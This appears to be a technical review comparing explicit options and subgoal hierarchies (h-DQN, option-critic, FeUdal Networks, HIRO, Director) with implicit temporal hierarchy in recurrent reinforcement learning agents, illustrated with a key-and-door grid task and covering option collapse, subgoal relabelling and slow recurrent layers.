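# Explicit options and subgoals versus implicit temporal hierarchy in recurrent reinforcement learning agents

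## Two ways for an agent to act over long stretches of time

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The agent acts in small steps, often many per second in a video game, but most worthwhile goals take hundreds or thousands of steps. The usual solution is temporal abstraction, which means treating many consecutive time steps as one unit when deciding, learning or remembering.

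Designers have two main ways to make an agent act over long stretches of time. They can build an explicit hierarchy, in which a higher level chooses a subgoal (an intermediate target) or a skill and stores that choice in a dedicated variable, while a lower level picks the small actions that carry it out. Or they can give the agent a recurrent memory, sometimes with a fast and a slow layer, and train it without specifying a hierarchy. Any long-range structure that forms in the memory is an implicit hierarchy, since no variable is designed to represent a subgoal or skill. Few experiments have compared the two approaches directly, so it is hard to tell which generalises better.

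### States, rewards and returns

An agent starts in a room with a key and a locked door, which leads to a second room containing the exit. The agent must fetch the key, open the door and reach the exit. The Farama Foundation's *Door Key* is a standard version of this task, on grids from 5×5 to 16×16 squares.

At each time step the environment is in some state: the agent's position and direction, the key's location, and whether the door is locked. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. *Door Key* has seven actions, five of which are useful: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, and toggle the door. These are primitive actions, the smallest moves the environment allows.

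The reward in *Door Key* is zero until the agent reaches the exit, when it becomes 1 − 0.9 × (steps used ÷ steps allowed). An agent that uses half its allowed steps gets 0.55, and one that runs out of steps gets nothing. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) describes a close variant that also gives no separate reward for taking the key or unlocking the door. A reward like this is called sparse because it comes rarely, often only when the whole task is done.

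Learning aims to maximise the expected return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, write it in the standard form:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, delaying a reward by 100 steps reduces its discounted value to about 37% of what it was, and delaying it by 500 steps reduces it to less than 1%.

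A flat agent chooses one primitive action per step and has no separate level for subgoals or skills. Suppose the shortest solution takes 20 actions. A flat agent that starts by acting at random draws from 5²⁰ sequences, about 95 trillion, and almost none of them reach the exit. An agent that already had three working skills (go to the key, open the door, go to the exit) would only have to find the right order among 27 sequences of three choices. This comparison favors the agent with skills because it leaves out the training those skills require. Klissarov and colleagues warn that finding a task's hierarchical structure can take more experience and computation than solving the task with a flat agent.

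### Memory

An agent in *Door Key* sees only a 7×7 patch of squares, so *Subgoal-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) treats even an 8×8 map as partially observable, meaning the current observation does not reveal the full state. The agent may pass the door, turn away to look for the key, and later need to find the door again. A policy that depends only on the current view cannot use what the agent saw earlier. In the variant from *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, the agent observes whether it has collected the key, so it does not need to remember that, but it still needs to remember the layout of the map.

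The common remedy is a recurrent network. It keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state $h_t$, and at each step computes a new one from the old one and the current observation $x_t$:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The policy then reads its action probabilities from $h_t$. Most agents discussed here use the long short-term memory (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. In its now standard form it adds a store $c_t$ with gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at every step:

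$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$

Here $\tilde{c}_t$ is the candidate new content, $f_t$ sets how much old content stays, $i_t$ sets how much new content enters, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. Where $f_t$ is close to 1 and $i_t$ is close to 0, the old content stays almost unchanged, so information about where the door was can last for many steps. A third gate controls how much of the store reaches $h_t$.

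Backpropagation through time trains such a network by treating its successive steps as one long chain and passing the error back along it to find how each weight contributed. Long chains take a lot of computation, so practitioners cut them. In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017) cut the chain after 400 steps for their own two-level agent and, unless they stated otherwise, after 40 for the flat LSTM agent they compared it with. If the agent saw the door 60 steps before it needed it, a 40-step chain carries no error back to that moment. Comparing a hierarchical agent with a flat one can therefore also mean comparing a long training window with a short one, though Vezhnevets and colleagues did try other lengths for the LSTM.

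### The key and the door under each design

In *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016) built an agent with an explicit hierarchy, h-DQN, for almost exactly this problem. They tested it on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player needs a key to pass through doors. The higher level of the agent picks an object on the screen as the goal, such as the key. The lower level chooses joystick moves and receives its own reward when the player's character reaches that object. The goal stays the same until the character reaches it or the episode ends, and then the higher level picks again.

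In the grid example, the goal variable would hold "key" for perhaps eight steps, then "door", then "exit". The higher level would have three decisions to learn from instead of 20. The lower level would learn even from attempts that never reach the exit, since it gets a reward for reaching the key. However, someone has to define the goals, and Kulkarni and colleagues wrote a custom object detector to supply the candidates. A ready-made skill can also be too rigid. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a door that sticks and needs an unusual push and jiggle, where a fixed door-opening skill might fail but a flexible low-level policy could succeed.

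Hierarchy and memory are separate design decisions, and an agent can have either without the other. h-DQN has a hierarchy, but its networks take in only the last four frames of the game, and Kulkarni and colleagues list short-term memory among the components it still lacks.

A flat agent with an LSTM could be trained on the same task, with the five useful actions and the reward at the exit. If training succeeds, the hidden state will probably differ before and after the agent picks up the key, and that difference may last long enough to influence every action on the way to the door. In effect, the agent would have a key phase and a door phase without anyone having to program them or list subgoals. It could also change course at any step, for example if it found the door already open. But the agent has to explore one action at a time until it first reaches the reward, and distinct phases are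 not guaranteed to form. To check whether they have, a researcher has to examine the network's internal activity, for example with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a given fact from that activity.

### Where the contrast comes from

The wording of the contrast comes from *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018). The paper describes agents trained to play Capture the Flag, a first-person video game in which two teams try to steal each other's flags. Each game lasts five minutes, and each player takes 4,500 actions. The agent's memory has a fast core that updates at every step and a slow core that updates every τ steps (the tick interval).

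They wrote that some earlier agents "construct explicit hierarchical goals or skills", citing the 1999 options framework, the option-critic (its later neural version) and FeUdal Networks. They placed their own agent closer to work on "hierarchical temporal representations", citing recurrent networks from the 1990s onwards that compress their history or run different parts at different speeds. Jaderberg, David Silver and Koray Kavukcuoglu had worked on both approaches, having co-written both this paper and the FeUdal Networks paper.

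In that sentence, they describe the designs as related, but no experiment supports the comparison. The tournaments included versions of the agent without certain components, simpler learning agents, scripted bots and people, but no agent with options or subgoals.

### Three tests for placing a system

An option is a skill made up of a policy, a rule for where it may start and a rule for when it ends. Klissarov and colleagues describe several choices that designers make when they build options, and three of these work as tests for any agent. The naming test is whether a variable is designed to represent the current subgoal or skill. The training test is whether the lower level has its own training signal, apart from the reward for the whole task. The holding test is whether a rule keeps the chosen subgoal or skill in place for several steps.

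The agent in *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) has numbered options and learns when each should end, but it is trained entirely on the task reward, which is a good reason to keep the tests separate.

| System | Naming | Training | Holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| h-DQN (Kulkarni and colleagues) | Yes: an object on the screen | Yes: a reward for reaching it | Yes: until reached, or the episode ends |
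| FeUdal Networks (Vezhnevets and colleagues) | Yes: a direction in an internal space | Yes, on top of the task reward | Partly: a new goal every step, with the last ten pooled |
| Option-critic (Bacon and colleagues) | Yes: a numbered option | No | Yes: a learned termination function |
| Capture the Flag agent (Jaderberg and colleagues) | No | No | Partly: the slow core's state stays fixed for τ steps |
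| Flat LSTM agent | No | No | No |

Several of these entries are open to question. The option-critic's termination function gives, for each state, the probability that the running option ends, so the design passes the holding test in principle. But Vezhnevets and colleagues report that options learned this way tend to collapse, either into one option that does the whole task or into a new choice at every step, in which case the termination function does not hold any option for longer than a step.

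In FeUdal Networks, how the goals are trained matters as much as the architecture. Vezhnevets and colleagues point out that they could have trained the whole network end to end on the lower level's actions, but the goals would then have become "just internal latent variables of the model", meaning internal quantities whose meaning is learned in training. The same network's hierarchy would then have been mostly implicit.

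The Capture the Flag agent learns an internal reward built from game points, such as those for picking up a flag, but this reward goes to the agent as a whole. Another training term keeps the fast core's output close to what the slow core predicts, which links the two layers without giving the fast core a target to reach.

A system can even move from implicit to explicit hierarchy after training. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained models to predict the next action and observation of expert agents that visited coloured locations in a set order. The data did not record the experts' goals, but in a grid world a linear probe could read the current subgoal from the model's activity. They then froze the model and added a second network that steers its middle layers, holding one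 steering signal for a variable number of steps before switching. The frozen model fails the naming and holding tests alone but passes both with the second network. It was trained to imitate experts, with no reward for reaching a chosen subgoal. Because these base models learned by prediction, the result does not show that a recurrent agent trained on reward would form the same structure.

The difference between explicit and implicit hierarchy is therefore one of degree. Klissarov and colleagues go further and argue that the algorithm defines hierarchy, whatever the architecture, and that a single network may encode options implicitly in its weights. Their argument seems right about FeUdal Networks. It also means that the word "hierarchical" in a paper's title is little guide to how an agent works, and that a comparison is informative only when it is clear which of the three properties differed.

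### What "generalises better" can mean

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) stress in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that generalisation is a class of problems, and that progress on some of them could worsen performance on others. Zero-shot generalisation is performance on new maps, tasks or partners without further training. Five versions of it matter for comparing explicit and implicit hierarchy.

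The most common test uses new maps, where the key, the door and the walls move but the task stays the same. Of the 55 test environments that Kirk and colleagues list, 42 vary the starting state in this way. The difficulty of the test depends on the training maps. An agent that trains on a fixed set of 200 levels can overfit to them. If an agent instead trains on an endless supply of random maps, with a few held back for testing, Kirk and colleagues consider the test weak because it rules out little beyond memorising. Capture the Flag uses this second setup, in which a generator makes a new map for each game and some random seeds are reserved for evaluation.

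New partners are a different challenge, as when a second agent that never appeared in training carries the key. Jaderberg and colleagues tested how their agents handle new partners by putting them in teams with people. Kirk and colleagues leave new co-players out of their survey, saying that the methods for handling them tend to be quite different.

Longer tasks have more stages than any task in training, such as three keys and three doors after practice with one of each. Recombined tasks put familiar subgoals in a new order, and success on them is compositional generalisation. Linguists and machine learning researchers call the ability to handle longer tasks "productivity" and the ability to handle recombined ones "systematicity". Experiments often test both together. Kobayashi and colleagues use test tasks that are longer than the training tasks and also in new orders, so success requires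 both abilities, and a failure would not show which one the agent lacked.

When the dynamics change, the same actions have different effects. For example, "forward" sometimes fails after the floor becomes slippery. Such changes are rarer in the benchmarks, where 19 of the 55 environments vary the dynamics and only one varies the dynamics alone.

Papers on hierarchy often report faster learning on the training task, which is different from generalisation. Kulkarni and colleagues' agent scored about 400 points per episode on Montezuma's Revenge, where DQN, a standard flat agent, scored 0. This is evidence about exploration, since both scores come from the game in which the agents trained, and Kulkarni's agent also had a custom object detector. Bacon and colleagues come closer to testing generalisation. They trained agents to reach a goal in a grid of four rooms, moved the goal after 1,000 episodes,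 and found that the option-critic recovered faster than two flat methods, averaged over 350 runs. But the agents kept learning after the move, so the experiment measured how fast they relearned. A zero-shot test would require freezing the agents before moving the goal.

Even a proper zero-shot score combines how well an agent does on its training tasks with how much performance it loses on new ones. Suppose one agent averages 0.9 on its training maps and 0.7 on new ones, while another averages 0.6 and 0.55. The first does better on new maps, but its score drops by 0.2, compared with 0.05 for the second. Kirk and colleagues call this drop the generalisation gap and advise against ranking agents by it alone, since a policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero. They recommend judging agents by their performance on the test tasks, and using the gap to break ties or when a predictable score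 matters more than a high one.

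## How agents with explicit options or subgoals work

When a designer supplies an agent's options in advance, the mathematics is similar to that of a flat agent. Training the higher and lower levels at the same time causes most of the difficulty, because each level depends on another that is still changing.

### Options and their values

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined an option as a triple:

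$$o = \langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$$

Here $I$ is the set of states in which the option may start, $\pi$ is its policy, and $\beta(s)$ is its termination function, applied when the agent arrives in state $s$. In their example of an option for opening a door, $I$ contains the states with a door, $\pi$ reaches for, grasps and turns the knob, and $\beta$ ends the option once the door is open. A policy over options, $\mu$, then picks the next option from those that may start in the current state.

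A primitive action also fits this definition, as an option that always ends after one step. An agent can therefore use the same method to choose between single actions and longer skills.

The running option also works as a small memory, even in an agent without a recurrent network. Sutton and colleagues mention an agent with one option for picking up an object and another for putting it down. The two options may select different actions in the same state, so the agent's next action depends on which option it chose earlier.

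To choose well, the higher level needs to know the value $Q^\mu(s,o)$ of starting option $o$ in state $s$. The Bellman equation over options defines it from the rewards collected while the option runs and the value of the state where it ends:

$$Q^\mu(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[ r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k} + \gamma^k V^\mu(s_{t+k}) \right]$$

Here $k$ is the number of steps the option lasts, which can vary from run to run, and $V^\mu(s_{t+k})$ is the expected return from the state where the option ends. Setting $k = 1$ gives the equation for a flat agent.

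The discount factor is raised to the power $k$ because the option takes $k$ steps, even though the higher level made only one decision. Suppose two options both lead to a state worth 1, with no reward on the way, and one takes 4 steps while the other takes 20. With γ = 0.99, the first is worth about 0.96 and the second about 0.82. A single factor of γ would make both worth 0.99, so the agent would have no reason to prefer the shorter one. It would also value the same 20 actions at 0.82 when it chose them one by one and at 0.99 when it ran them as an option, and the longer the option, the more the agent would overvalue it.

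Flat agents usually work in a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and colleagues prove that adding a fixed set of options turns an MDP into a semi-Markov decision process, in which actions take varying amounts of time. Learning methods for such problems already existed. One of them, a form of Q-learning, waits until the option ends in some state $s'$ and then updates its estimate once, with $r$ as the discounted reward collected on the way and α as the step size:

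$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha \left[ r + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o) \right]$$

Under standard conditions this converges to the best values the agent can get with those options, which may be lower than the best it could get with primitive actions. The result also assumes that the options stay fixed, which isn't true when the agent has to learn them.

### What options save in search

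In a task that lasts 12 steps, with 4 actions available at each step, there are 4¹², or about 16.8 million, possible action sequences. If the agent instead has 4 options that last 4 steps each, it makes only three choices, so there are 4³ = 64 possible option sequences.

The gain exists only if one of the 64 option sequences produces the needed behaviour. If each option always takes the same four actions, these sequences cover at most 64 of the 16.8 million action sequences, or one in 262,144. An agent that searches only those will never find a solution outside them.

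Sutton and colleagues tested options in a grid of four rooms joined by hallway cells. They wrote eight options by hand, each taking the agent from anywhere in a room to one of its two hallways. They computed the value of every cell by making repeated passes over the grid. When the goal was in a hallway, the options gave accurate values for every cell after two passes, while with primitive actions the accurate region grew by only one cell per pass. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could not completely solve the task because they all end at hallways.

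Adding the primitive actions back alongside the options solved that problem, and the values were close to correct everywhere by the fourth pass. But it also removes the saving in the count above. With 4 actions and 4 four-step options, there are about 19.2 million ways to fill 12 steps, more than with the actions alone. The remaining advantage is that a few choices can carry the agent, or its value estimates, a long way. But extra options can also slow planning when the initial value estimates are too optimistic, according to a result by Hauskrecht and colleagues that Sutton and colleagues cite.

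### Option-critic

Whoever wrote the hallway options had to know that hallways were useful. The option-critic of Bacon and colleagues needs only the number of options (eight for their Atari games). It drops the initiation set $I$, so any option can start in any state, and it learns everything else from the task reward.

There are three things to learn: a policy $\pi_o$ for each option, a termination function $\beta_o$ for each option, and the policy over options. A further component, the critic, estimates values. It needs to know what it is worth to arrive in a new state $s'$ while option $o$ is running:

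$$U(o,s') = (1-\beta_o(s'))\,Q(s',o) + \beta_o(s')\,V(s')$$

With probability $1-\beta_o(s')$ the option continues, which is worth $Q(s',o)$. Otherwise it ends and the agent chooses again, which is worth $V(s')$.

In the basic version of the algorithm, each time step goes as follows:

1. The running option's policy picks an action $a$ in state $s$, and the environment returns a reward $r$ and a new state $s'$.
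2. The critic moves its estimate for taking $a$ under option $o$ towards $r + \gamma U(o,s')$.
3. The option's policy changes in proportion to that estimate. In the Atari version, Bacon and colleagues subtract the option's average value first, so that better-than-average actions become more likely and worse ones less likely.
4. The termination function changes according to the advantage of the running option, $A(s',o) = Q(s',o) - V(s')$. If the advantage is negative, $\beta_o(s')$ goes up, and if it is positive, $\beta_o(s')$ goes down.
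5. The agent ends the option with probability $\beta_o(s')$. If it ends, the policy over options picks a new one, usually the one with the highest estimated value and occasionally one at random.

Suppose continuing is worth 0.5 in some state and choosing again is worth 0.6. The advantage of continuing is −0.1, so the option becomes more likely to end there. If continuing were worth 0.7, the option would become less likely to end there. The same rule applies in every state, so an option can learn to run through a corridor and stop at the door without anyone marking the door as a subgoal.

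Option-critic trains its options on the task reward. Bacon and colleagues argue that this is better than training each option on its own reward, which ignores how changing the option affects the return for the whole task. But the options have nothing to learn from until the agent finds some task reward, so when that reward is sparse, option-critic starts in much the same position as a flat agent.

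### How learned options collapse

Options trained only on the return tend to shrink until they last one step, because more chances to switch cannot lower the best achievable return. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* proves that an agent with fixed options does at least as well if it drops an option whenever choosing again is worth more. Primitive actions alone are enough to reach the optimum in any MDP. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) concludes that options trained only on the return will tend to disappear in the long run.

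The termination update also tends to shorten options. If the policy over options always picks the option with the highest value, $V(s')$ equals that value, so the running option's advantage is zero or negative. The update can then only raise the termination probability or leave it unchanged. Value estimates are also noisy, so another option will often look slightly better for a moment, and each time this happens, the update makes the running option more likely to end.

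Bacon and colleagues counter this by adding a small constant, 0.01, to the advantage. An option whose value is within 0.01 of the best one now gets longer. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, give a reason for such a constant. Since options are unnecessary for optimal behaviour, they argue, the point of having them must be to save an agent with limited computing power from deciding afresh at every step. They therefore charge the agent a deliberation cost η each time it switches. If an option continues with probability κ after each step, its average cost per step is

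$$(1 - \gamma\kappa)\,\eta$$

An option that always ends after one step has κ = 0 and incurs the full penalty η at every step. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.9, the penalty drops to about 11% of η. The termination update adds η to the advantage as a margin, in the same place where Bacon and colleagues add 0.01. But the agent now maximises the return minus the switching penalties, and someone has to choose the size of η.

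In the opposite collapse, a single option ends up doing the whole task. This happens easily because steps 3 and 4 train only the option that is running. If one option does slightly better early on, the policy over options picks it more often, so it gets more of the training and its lead grows. It can learn the entire task because each option's policy can pick any primitive action in any state. The Atari version shares all but the last layer of its network among the options, so rarely chosen options still benefit from better features, but their own action preferences hardly develop. A large η makes this collapse more likely, because an option never ends if no alternative is ever better by more than η.

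After either collapse, the agent is effectively flat. A comparison of option-critic with a flat agent therefore means little unless it also reports how long the options lasted and how many the agent used.

### Goals with their own reward

Another way to keep the lower level's behaviours distinct is to reward it for reaching whatever target the higher level sets. Dayan and Hinton tried this in a maze in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993). They divided the maze into quarters, then each quarter into quarters, and so on, with a manager for each region at each level. A middle-level manager could order the level below to move north, south, east or west, or to search for the goal within the current region.

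Under Dayan and Hinton's rule of reward hiding, a lower level gets a reward for carrying out the order from the level above, even if the order was a mistake, and gets nothing if it disobeys, even if it happens to reach the goal. The lower levels can therefore learn to move around competently before the agent has ever found the goal. A second rule, information hiding, gives each level the agent's position only at that level's own scale, so the higher levels have few states to learn about. The drawback, which Dayan and Hinton acknowledge, is that each lower level has to learn to carry out every possible order, including useless ones.

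Vezhnevets and colleagues turned this scheme into a two-level neural network called FeUdal Networks. Both levels receive the same processed version of the screen. The higher level converts it into an internal state $s_t$, a list of numbers, and outputs a goal $g_t$, which is a direction in the space of those states. The network adds up the most recent goals and compresses the sum to 16 numbers. The lower level has its own LSTM, which produces 16 numbers for each available action. The network multiplies these by the compressed goal to score each action, then converts the scores into probabilities. The compression step has no constant term, so the lower level cannot learn to replace the goal with a fixed input and ignore the higher level.

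The higher level learns from where the agent actually went over the next $c$ = 10 steps:

$$\nabla g_t = A_t^M \, \nabla_\theta \cos(s_{t+c} - s_t,\; g_t(\theta))$$

$A_t^M$ is the amount by which the return exceeded the higher level's estimate, and θ stands for the higher level's weights. The cosine is 1 when two directions match, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The update turns the goal towards the direction in which the internal state moved if the return was higher than the estimate, and away from it if the return was lower.

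The lower level gets an extra reward for moving in the recent goal directions:

$$r_t^I = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} \cos(s_t - s_{t-i},\; g_{t-i})$$

This reward measures only direction, not distance. Vezhnevets and colleagues chose directions because a lower level can cause a shift in some direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary place, and because the same direction can be useful in many states. In the submarine game Seaquest, for example, a single goal could mean "swim up for air" wherever the submarine is. They relaxed the feudal rule by also giving the lower level the task reward. A weight between 0 and 1 controls how much the goal reward adds to the task reward.

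The higher level's memory is a dilated LSTM, made up of ten groups of numbers that share the same weights. Each time step updates only one group, in rotation, so a group changes once every ten steps and can hold information for longer. The network as a whole still receives every observation and produces a new goal every step. Over the 400-step training window, each group is updated only 40 times, the same number as the flat LSTM agent in its usual 40-step window. FeUdal Networks therefore combines an explicit hierarchy with a slow memory. The slow memory does not explain the agent's advantage by itself, because Vezhnevets and colleagues found that a flat agent with a dilated LSTM generally did worse than one with an ordinary LSTM. But FeUdal Networks failed badly when the higher level used an ordinary LSTM instead. *HERAKLES* (2025), which re-implements the design as a baseline for agents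 built on language models, keeps both the ten-step goal horizon and the tenfold dilation.

### HIRO and the changing lower level

Suppose that early in training the higher level gives a simulated robot the goal of moving 5 units forward, and the robot, which can barely walk, moves 1 unit. The agent stores that attempt as "goal +5, ended at +1". A million steps later the robot walks well and the same goal would take it the full 5 units, so the stored record is no longer accurate. The higher level's actions are the goals it sets, and the same action now has a different result even though the environment hasn't changed.

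FeUdal Networks limit the damage by learning only from fresh experience, but this wastes data. Off-policy methods store past experience and learn from it repeatedly, so they need fewer attempts, but they also learn from the false records. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced HIRO, an agent designed to correct those records.

HIRO's goals are changes in the agent's own observations, such as the position and joint angles of a four-legged robot. A goal $g_t$ set in state $s_t$ asks the lower level to reach $s_t + g_t$. The higher level picks a new goal every $c$ steps, and in between a fixed formula updates the goal so that the target stays in the same place:

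$$g_{t+1} = s_t + g_t - s_{t+1}$$

If the robot is at position 2 and the goal is +5, the target is 7. After the robot moves to position 3, the goal becomes +4. The lower level's reward is minus the distance to the target, with no task reward at all:

$$r_t = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert_2$$

This reward is informative from the first step because the distance is computed directly from the observations. In FeUdal Networks, by contrast, directions in the internal space mean little until the network has learned a useful space. The observations must, however, contain quantities that make sensible targets, such as the robot's position. The pixels of a first-person view would be a poor choice.

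To correct an old record, HIRO keeps the actions, the reward and the final state as they were and replaces only the goal. The new goal should be one for which the current lower level would have taken the recorded actions. HIRO tests ten candidates: the original goal, the change that actually took place, and eight random goals close to that change. For each candidate $\tilde{g}$ it computes how far the recorded actions $a_i$ are from those the current lower-level policy $\mu^{lo}$ would take, and keeps the candidate with the smallest total:

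$$\sum_{i=t}^{t+c-1} \lVert a_i - \mu^{lo}(s_i, \tilde{g}_i) \rVert_2^2$$

In the example, a robot that now walks well would probably take those short, clumsy steps only if its goal were about +1. The record becomes "goal about +1, ended at +1", which matches how the current robot behaves.

The correction is approximate, since the ten candidates may not include a good match, and the current lower level may not produce the old actions under any goal. A simpler remedy is to train the lower level first and then freeze it, so the records never go out of date. But Nachum and colleagues found that freezing hurt performance on their harder navigation tasks, where later stages need movements the early training did not teach. Another alternative, hindsight relabelling, replaces the goal with the state the agent reached. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout*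 (2023) compared it with HIRO's method in a U-shaped maze, and HIRO's method did better.

HIRO multiplies the value of the next higher-level decision by a single factor of 0.99, whereas the options framework raises the discount factor to the power of the option's duration. HIRO's method does not favor any goal over another because every goal lasts equally long. It also makes the higher level give distant rewards more weight than it would with a discount at every step. HIRO has no recurrent memory, and its tasks do not need one. Its results are therefore evidence about subgoals in fully observed tasks, but they do not show whether subgoals can replace memory.

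### Director, with subgoals inside a recurrent world model

In *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022) combined explicit subgoals with a recurrent network that learns its own representation. Their agent, Director, has a world model, a network that compresses the history of images and actions into a state $s_t$ of 1,024 numbers and can predict future states and rewards without further images. The world model learns to reconstruct the images, predict the rewards and keep its states predictable, and its training involves no subgoals.

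Choosing 1,024 numbers as a goal would be very hard for the higher level, so a second network, the goal autoencoder, learns to compress each state into a short code and reconstruct the state from it. The code consists of eight variables, each with eight possible values. Every eight steps, the higher level picks a code, and the autoencoder turns it into a full state $g$ for the lower level to reach.

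There are 8⁸ possible codes, about 16.8 million, which equals the number of action sequences (4¹²) in the search example. Director's higher level therefore benefits from deciding only every eighth step, not from having a short list of skills to search. It also benefits from using codes made of separate parts, because it can apply what it learns about one code to others that share some of the same choices.

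The lower level's reward compares the goal with the state that follows its action:

$$r_t = \frac{g^\top s_{t+1}}{m^2}, \qquad m = \max(\lVert g \rVert, \lVert s_{t+1} \rVert)$$

This is the cosine, scaled down when the state and goal differ in length. A state that points in the goal's direction but is half as long scores 0.5. Hafner and colleagues avoided the plain cosine because it would encourage the lower level to stay near the origin, where a tiny movement is enough to point in any direction.

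In the standard version, the lower level receives only this reward, so Director follows Dayan and Hinton's reward hiding more strictly than FeUdal Networks do. The higher level receives the task reward plus a small bonus for reaching states that the autoencoder reconstructs badly, which are usually states the agent has rarely visited. Hafner and colleagues warn that without the bonus, the lower level might tend to return to familiar states because it has had the most practice there.

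Both levels train on sequences that the world model generates. For the higher level, Director keeps every eighth state and adds up the rewards in between. For the lower level, it cuts the sequence into eight-step pieces with one goal each. The current lower level produces all the actions in these sequences, so there are no outdated goals to relabel. The lower level still changes, but the higher level always trains on its latest version, as long as the world model accurately predicts what that version will do.

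Director passes the naming, training and holding tests for an explicit hierarchy, but both of its levels depend on a recurrent state that isn't divided into subgoals. If the agent has to remember a door it passed earlier, the world model's state has to retain that information. Director's success therefore cannot show that subgoals make a learned memory unnecessary. Hafner and colleagues compared Director with DreamerV2, a flat agent that also learns a recurrent world model and whose code they built on. This comparison can show what subgoals add to a learned memory, but DreamerV2 also lacks Director's bonus for rarely visited states, so the hierarchy is not the only difference between the two.

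The fixed interval of eight steps is a simplification. If the lower level reaches its goal early, it cannot get a new one until the interval ends, and Hafner and colleagues suggest switching goals as soon as the current one is reached. A later design, *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), also uses learned world models at several timescales but has no trained policy. It searches for actions whose predicted result comes closest to a goal image, executes the first few and then plans again. Its stated reasons for adding a hierarchy include that the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially and prediction errors accumulate as plans get longer.

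### Subgoals out of reach

Rewarding the lower level for reaching subgoals prevents its behaviours from merging, but the higher level can then set a subgoal that the lower level cannot reach, a problem option-critic does not have. In one of HIRO's test tasks, a movable block stands between the robot and its target. If the higher level sets a subgoal straight ahead, the lower level's reward increases as the robot walks forward, but the robot pushes the block until it seals off the path. To succeed, the robot must first go left around the block and then push it aside. The lower level's reward measures straight-line distance regardless of obstacles, so the higher level has to learn to set the detour as a series of subgoals.

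An unreachable subgoal wastes experience at both levels. The lower level trains on an impossible task, and the higher level learns little about the value of reaching the subgoal. Dayan and Hinton's system was slower than a flat agent at first, partly because it had to learn not to attempt impossible moves. It also updated a higher level's estimates only when the levels below had achieved the subgoal they were given, so the higher level learned nothing from failed attempts.

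The later designs reduce the problem. FeUdal Networks use directions, which the lower level can follow at least partly from almost anywhere. HIRO limits the size of each goal, for example to 10 units of horizontal movement. Director's autoencoder trains on states the agent has visited, so its goals tend to resemble real states, and Hafner and colleagues report that the higher level often learns to pick the most distant goals that the lower level can achieve. But the agent may still be unable to reach a previously visited state from its current one. Each Director goal also specifies the entire state, including details that do not matter for the task, and Hafner and colleagues suggest goals that cover only the relevant parts.

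Relabelling can make unreachable subgoals harder to detect. If the robot fails to pass a wall and the agent replaces the original goal with the place the robot reached, the agent records a success and loses the evidence that the original goal was impossible. HIRO's method is safer because it keeps the original goal among its ten candidates. If the current lower level would still walk into the wall in the same way when given that goal, the goal matches the recorded actions well, so HIRO can keep it and the attempt still counts as a failure.

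## How recurrent agents with fast and slow layers work

A recurrent agent without subgoals avoids the problem of setting unreachable ones, but it still has to learn what to keep in memory over hundreds of steps, and the training signal for that fades as the number of steps grows. One remedy is to add a layer that changes more slowly than the rest. Researchers tried this on artificial sequences, speech, text and robot movements before Jaderberg and colleagues used it in their Capture the Flag agent.

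### Why a slow layer helps memory

Suppose an agent passes a door and needs to find it again 100 steps later. Backpropagation through time carries the error back through 100 updates of the hidden state, and each update multiplies it by some factor. El Hihi and Bengio explain in *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies* (1996) that a network stores information reliably only if these factors stay below 1, so that small disturbances die out, but multiplying the error by many such factors shrinks it towards zero.

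If each update multiplies the error by 0.9, about 0.003% of it remains after 100 updates. A layer that updates every 16 steps covers the same 100 steps in about six updates, which leaves about 53%. Real networks multiply by matrices instead of single numbers, but the effect is similar. Information about the door also passes through only about six updates on its way forward.

The design is based on the assumption that long-range dependencies do not rely on exact timing. An agent may need to remember that it passed a door, but it rarely needs to remember on which step. El Hihi and Bengio compared networks with one, two, three, four and six time scales on a task where the first three inputs determined the answer and noise filled the rest of the sequence. Adding time scales made it easier to learn sequences of up to 100 steps. It also helped on a second dataset, but a network with four time scales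 had generated that data, which gave the design an advantage.

### What sets the slow rate

El Hihi and Bengio fixed each layer's update rate in advance. A few years earlier, Schmidhuber's *Learning Complex, Extended Sequences Using the Principle of History Compression* (1992) had used prediction errors to determine when the higher network updates. A lower network learns to predict its next input. A correctly predicted input carries no new information, so the higher network updates only when a prediction fails, using the unexpected input and the time it occurred. In a grid world, the higher network would rarely update along a long, plain corridor but would update at an unexpected door.

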